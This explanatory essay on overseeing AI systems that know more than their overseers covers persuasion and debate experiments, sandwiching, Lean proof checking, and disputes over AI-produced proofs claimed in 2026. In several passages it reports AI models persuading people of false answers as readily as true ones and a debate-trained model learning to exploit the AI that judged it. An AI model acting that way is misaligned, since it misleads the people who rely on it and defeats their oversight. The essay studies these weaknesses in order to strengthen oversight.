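The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, they were still 4.1 points behind. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead disappeared. Normally it sent 294 words at a time with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

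Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across the 13 groups of persuaders they compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Slowing the AI down also changed the length and pace of its messages, so the claims themselves may not have made the difference. Listeners were about as likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of its claims were false.

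In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, or after an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had faded. The AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer measurable.

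These conversations were about policies and donations, so nobody could mark the listeners right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions in science, logic and probability that had definite answers. Students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. On the fifth of these, it always argued against the student's original answer.

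In the first experiment, the AI persuaded students on that question 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. This difference could have been due to chance. If the AI is equally likely to argue for either, an answer that a student has just accepted has a 76 ÷ (76 + 82), or 48%, chance of being true. She therefore can't use her feeling that the argument was good to judge whether its conclusion is correct. Jones and colleagues chose questions that the students were very unsure about. People who start out more confident are harder to mislead, but people who consult a superior source are often unsure too.

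A track record helped these students only when they were told the right answers. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues told them the right answer after each conversation. An AI that had been right four times out of four persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%. Across the series of experiments, when people were not told the right answers, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People could not tell from the conversation alone which kind of AI they had.

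The people who read debates mostly moved towards the truth, perhaps because an opponent can attack false claims. Word limits also helped. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words a turn, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100, so neither side could overwhelm the judge with claims. At five minutes a claim, a judge would need about three hours to check 37 claims, but only an hour to check 12. She can also insist that a source make its case with a few claims that she has time to check, though the source would still choose which ones.

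### Questions whose answers somebody already knows

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study people supervising systems that know more than they do. Non-experts use an AI system to do a task they could not do well alone, and experts provide the standard for marking the results. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between the two groups'. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early example, in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people did alone.

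Sandwiching can show whether a procedure brings non-experts closer to experts, but not what would happen if the system were better than the experts too, because nobody could mark the answers. Carro and colleagues accept that no current experiment fully reproduces that situation. Computers can do some of the marking. Elasky and colleagues, for example, ran each program on test cases and compared each grid with the stored solution. But somebody had to write the tests and the puzzles, and a program can pass every test and still contain a mistake that nobody thought to check for.

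Choosing questions with known answers may also make debate look better than it is. People have usually settled these questions with evidence they can understand, and an honest debater can show that evidence to the judge. Such experiments are therefore likely to leave out the debates that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which an argument contains a mistake that neither side can find.

The answers used to mark judges can also be wrong. Researchers running a debate experiment on the age of the Earth in 1890 might well have relied on physicists and used Kelvin's answer. They would have marked a judge wrong for correctly believing that the Earth was billions of years old, and a procedure that led judges to agree with Kelvin would have seemed to work. Such experiments can't measure how well judges avoid mistakes that the people marking them also make.

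These experiments are also limited because their AI debaters had little chance to learn the judges' weaknesses. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments, but nobody trained a system over thousands of debates to persuade its human judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training AI systems to debate mathematics made their answers more accurate but also taught them to exploit the AI that judged them. A human judge who does well against today's debaters might do worse against one trained to persuade people like her.

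Researchers can still widen the gap in stages, using questions whose answers they can check, and see how quickly performance falls. Engels and others did this in 2025 with AI systems supervising stronger ones in four games, and Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best for a given difference in skill, but that every method worked less often as the stronger system improved. Such a trend gives some warning of what to expect from a larger gap. A judge who applied it to questions that no person can answer would have to assume that it continues there, which none of these experiments can test.

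## Mathematicians judging proofs written by AI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had to judge hundreds of new answers. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its AI systems had settled questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Mathematics has a clearer standard of correctness than most fields, because a proof fails if a single necessary step does not follow. But experts can take years to check a long proof. In February OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In September the company published a proof along with a version that a computer could check.

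### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning. Lean is the best known. The user writes the definitions, states the theorem and gives the proof. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts each step of the proof only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems.

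Lean would reject the false proof that 2 = 1 at the line that divides by a − b. Its rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero, which is impossible here because a equals b. Lean would reject the same line even if the conclusion were believable.

An AI system can write the whole proof, and it doesn't matter how unreliable the system is as long as the kernel rejects bad steps. In the language of complexity theory, the AI system is the prover and the kernel is the verifier. Anyone with the file can run the check on her own computer. She should also make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which marks an unproved step.

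A mathematician who uses a proof assistant's kernel to check a proof is assessing it indirectly, since she doesn't follow the argument herself. The check shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. She still has to read the statement and its definitions and assess directly whether they mean what she thinks they mean.

This can go wrong even in a single line. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write it in Lean as follows:

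*For every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p − q ≤ 2.*

This statement does not require p and q to be different, even though it looks right. A proof can use the same prime greater than N for both, which gives a difference of 0. Euclid proved that such a prime always exists, so Lean would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with twin primes.

Adding the condition that p and q are different does not repair the statement. When Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the answer never goes below zero, so 101 − 997 is 0. The statement is therefore still easy to prove with any two primes where p is smaller than q. The writer has to require p to be greater than q. A careful reader who knows no Lean could notice that p and q might be equal, but she would need to know how Lean defines subtraction to notice the second problem.

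Some mathematicians had foreseen this danger. According to The Next Web, the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement about AI and mathematics, warned that formal proofs can mislead too, because someone has to translate between the machine's version of a concept and the human one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem. Under A and B the flow always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

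On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed a proof of C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and its speed grows without limit although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and produced a proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 more hours. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

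Statements C and D allow an outside force, so the proof does not show that a fluid left to itself can break down. A person who read only that AI had solved Navier–Stokes might think it does.

Mathematicians accepted the result unusually quickly. Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check had given them confidence in it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that they believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans". He thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. Lean had closed the capacity gap in checking the proof but barely narrowed the gap in understanding it.

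Without Lean, readers would have had to rely much more on how the paper looked. In *Proof by intimidation*, a Live Science article from before the September announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, and emphasised the wrong things. An expert could therefore learn something about a proof from its style before checking a line. Tao said that "AI has broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Style was misleading in the opposite way for the Navier–Stokes paper, which was nearly unreadable although its main result was apparently correct.

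Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of proof assistants, was less troubled by proofs that nobody understands. He told Live Science that a paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. That is true, but a reader who gets stuck on one part can write to the person who wrote it. Nobody had written and understood a part of OpenAI's proof in this way, so at first readers had no one to ask.

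### What the advisory group asked for

On September 21, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They formed it after OpenAI approached some of them, but they take no payment and have no say in the company's decisions.

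AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) start from the traditional rule that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-produced proof should publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. The rest of the recommendations are for proofs that nobody understands yet. The table groups the main recommendations by the gap they would narrow.

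| What the company should provide | Gap | What it lets a mathematician do |
|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof where possible, and a clear statement of what remains unformalised | Capacity | Accept that the formal theorem follows without checking every step |
| Data linking the written proof to the Lean code | Capacity | Compare the two without searching for the matching passages |
| The model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Information | Judge the process that produced the proof |
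| How it chose the problems, and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Information | Estimate how often an unchecked proof is wrong |
| A readable paper that credits earlier work, and money for people to study it | Capacity | Come to understand the proof |

AGMAI wanted existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money, so that companies would not direct the research. It also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use.

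The number of failures matters because the published proofs are selected, like coin tosses that someone has chosen to show. Suppose a company's own checks catch 95% of wrong proofs and never reject a right one. If its model tried 1,000 problems and got 400 right, 30 of the 600 wrong proofs would pass the checks, and 93% of the published proofs would be right. If the model tried 4,000 problems and got 400 right, 180 wrong proofs would pass, and only 69% of the published proofs would be right. A reader who can't check the proofs herself therefore needs to know how many problems the model tried. She doesn't need this number for a Lean proof, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on it.

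### Seven hundred papers at once

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that the company claimed to have formalised about 300 of the main results. Experts would have to judge the rest by reading them. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a paper about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

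Lee also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the well-known results a serious hallucination. She then had two sources to judge. A specific criticism, such as a line number and a counterexample, would have been more useful, because she or a colleague could have checked it.

Errors soon appeared. Citing the website Retraction Watch, Mint reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems in their proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but that figure includes only the errors found by then.

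OpenAI followed the advisory group's recommendations only in part. It kept a public list of its corrections but, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, did not publish the prompts or the name of the model. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the whole enterprise, calling the release a demonstration of power and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association objected to how OpenAI publishes mathematics, so it could consistently hold this view even if every result turned out to be true.

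Tom's Hardware also quotes Tao, who noticed in October that the new results were leading to far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do. Mathematicians test proofs partly in seminars, where the audience can ask why a step works and will often find out if the speaker doesn't know. With fewer seminars, a mistake in one of the unformalised papers might take longer to find.

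### A correct Lean proof of a different argument

Lean would reject a calculation with a wrong sign, but an AI system that translates a paper into Lean may correct the sign, leaving the Lean proof right and the paper wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), released on the same day as OpenAI's 722 papers, showed that something like this happens.

They began with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They wrote a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the written proof was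 sound.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives (its rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of a second function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. That theorem is correct, and m + 4 derivatives may well be enough, but the theorem does not prove that they are.

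This difference looks harmless. The paper's argument needs a certain infinite sum to be finite, and it is, although the Lean proof uses another sum that shrinks faster. The second mismatch is larger, and concerns a limit on how much the pressure can contribute to one of the equations. The Lean code has a different formula for this limit and derives it by a different method, so neither version simply follows from the other.

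Finding such mismatches is slow, although AI can help. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma on derivatives, it took less than four minutes to point to the relevant lines in the paper and the code, which they could then compare for themselves. People judging a debate do much the same when a debater tells them where to look.

The three mathematicians say that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is right, but they do not say that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who uses a lemma from the paper can't assume that a computer has checked it.

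Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method could guarantee a faithful translation into Lean. An AI system must first settle what any ambiguous passage means, and they show that doing this for every possible text is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. People can still compare one particular paper with one particular Lean proof, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this work, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

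At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on October 29, Buzzard said the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times. Readers could have found the mismatches more easily if OpenAI had supplied the links between text and code that the advisory group recommended.

### Three more claims in October

On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results. One concerned the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room an infinitely thin needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions.

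Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that in the hardest cases the time needed to tell whether a set of logical statements is consistent must grow exponentially with the number of statements, as it does when someone fills in a truth table. A disproof would mean that a faster method exists, though it might still be too slow to use. OpenAI published the AI's output on both problems so that experts could start work on it.

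OpenAI did not publish its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium Prize Problem on this subject requires showing that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. According to company dates quoted by the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models produced a written proof on September 9, and the Lean version was complete on October 16. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, who would decide when to release it.

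Until then, outsiders lacked information that no amount of skill could replace. They could assess the claim only indirectly, from the company's record, its interest in impressing investors before a planned stock market launch, and the reputations of the five physicists. It was reasonable to suspend judgement. The supporting reasons were in a file that OpenAI could have published that day, so outsiders had no need to suppose that these reasons were beyond human understanding. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* notes that the advisory group called for immediate release.

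### Whether the theorem was the right one

The committee did not try to follow all 1,147 pages. In their second statement, on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the written one. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the Lean proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that it was about a million lines long, and quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

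Douglas and colleagues' fourth statement, on November 25, showed that this check had mattered. They wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The theorem had the same kind of fault as the formal statement about twin primes, which was true and provable but was not what its writer meant. No computer check of the proof could have revealed this. The physicists devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them.

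Woit was not convinced that even this was the theorem people wanted. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he quotes Arthur Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the result. He argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence.

Mathematicians can approach a theory like this through a series of approximations that they hope will settle on the theory itself. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations must settle on something, but not what it is. For example, in the endless list 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the entries in odd positions settle on 0 and those in even positions on 1, so someone who knows only that some of the entries settle doesn't know on which number.

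The dispute is over what "exists" has to mean, and nobody in it has claimed that Lean accepted a bad step. A layperson can look up the sentence that Woit quotes and see that it is there. She can also learn that Jaffe, who helped write that sentence, sits on the committee that was satisfied, and that Witten, in Mint, called the proof a very important milestone. But she can't tell whether the committee's stronger tests establish the properties that the sentence requires unless she knows the field or trusts someone who does.

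The committee and Woit also disagree about the delay. Douglas and colleagues argue that a short, fixed hold lets a group like theirs publish a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. They had found a formal theorem that was too weak, and earlier work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the secrecy left people unable to challenge OpenAI's misleading claims for a month. He seems right about this case, because OpenAI had already announced the result publicly and the hold kept back only the evidence. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that other groups began using AI to write their own explanations of the Lean code within hours of its release.

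On November 25 the committee released everything else it had, marking each item as unassessed. It said it would not delay further releases until physicists had discussed what the policy should be.

The new material includes work on two other theories. OpenAI had described one of them as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. Woit objects that this theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that model. The committee's assessments of both theories were still highly incomplete when he wrote. Even if Lean verifies every line about the theory Woit objects to, physicists will have to decide whether it is a unified completion of the Standard Model.
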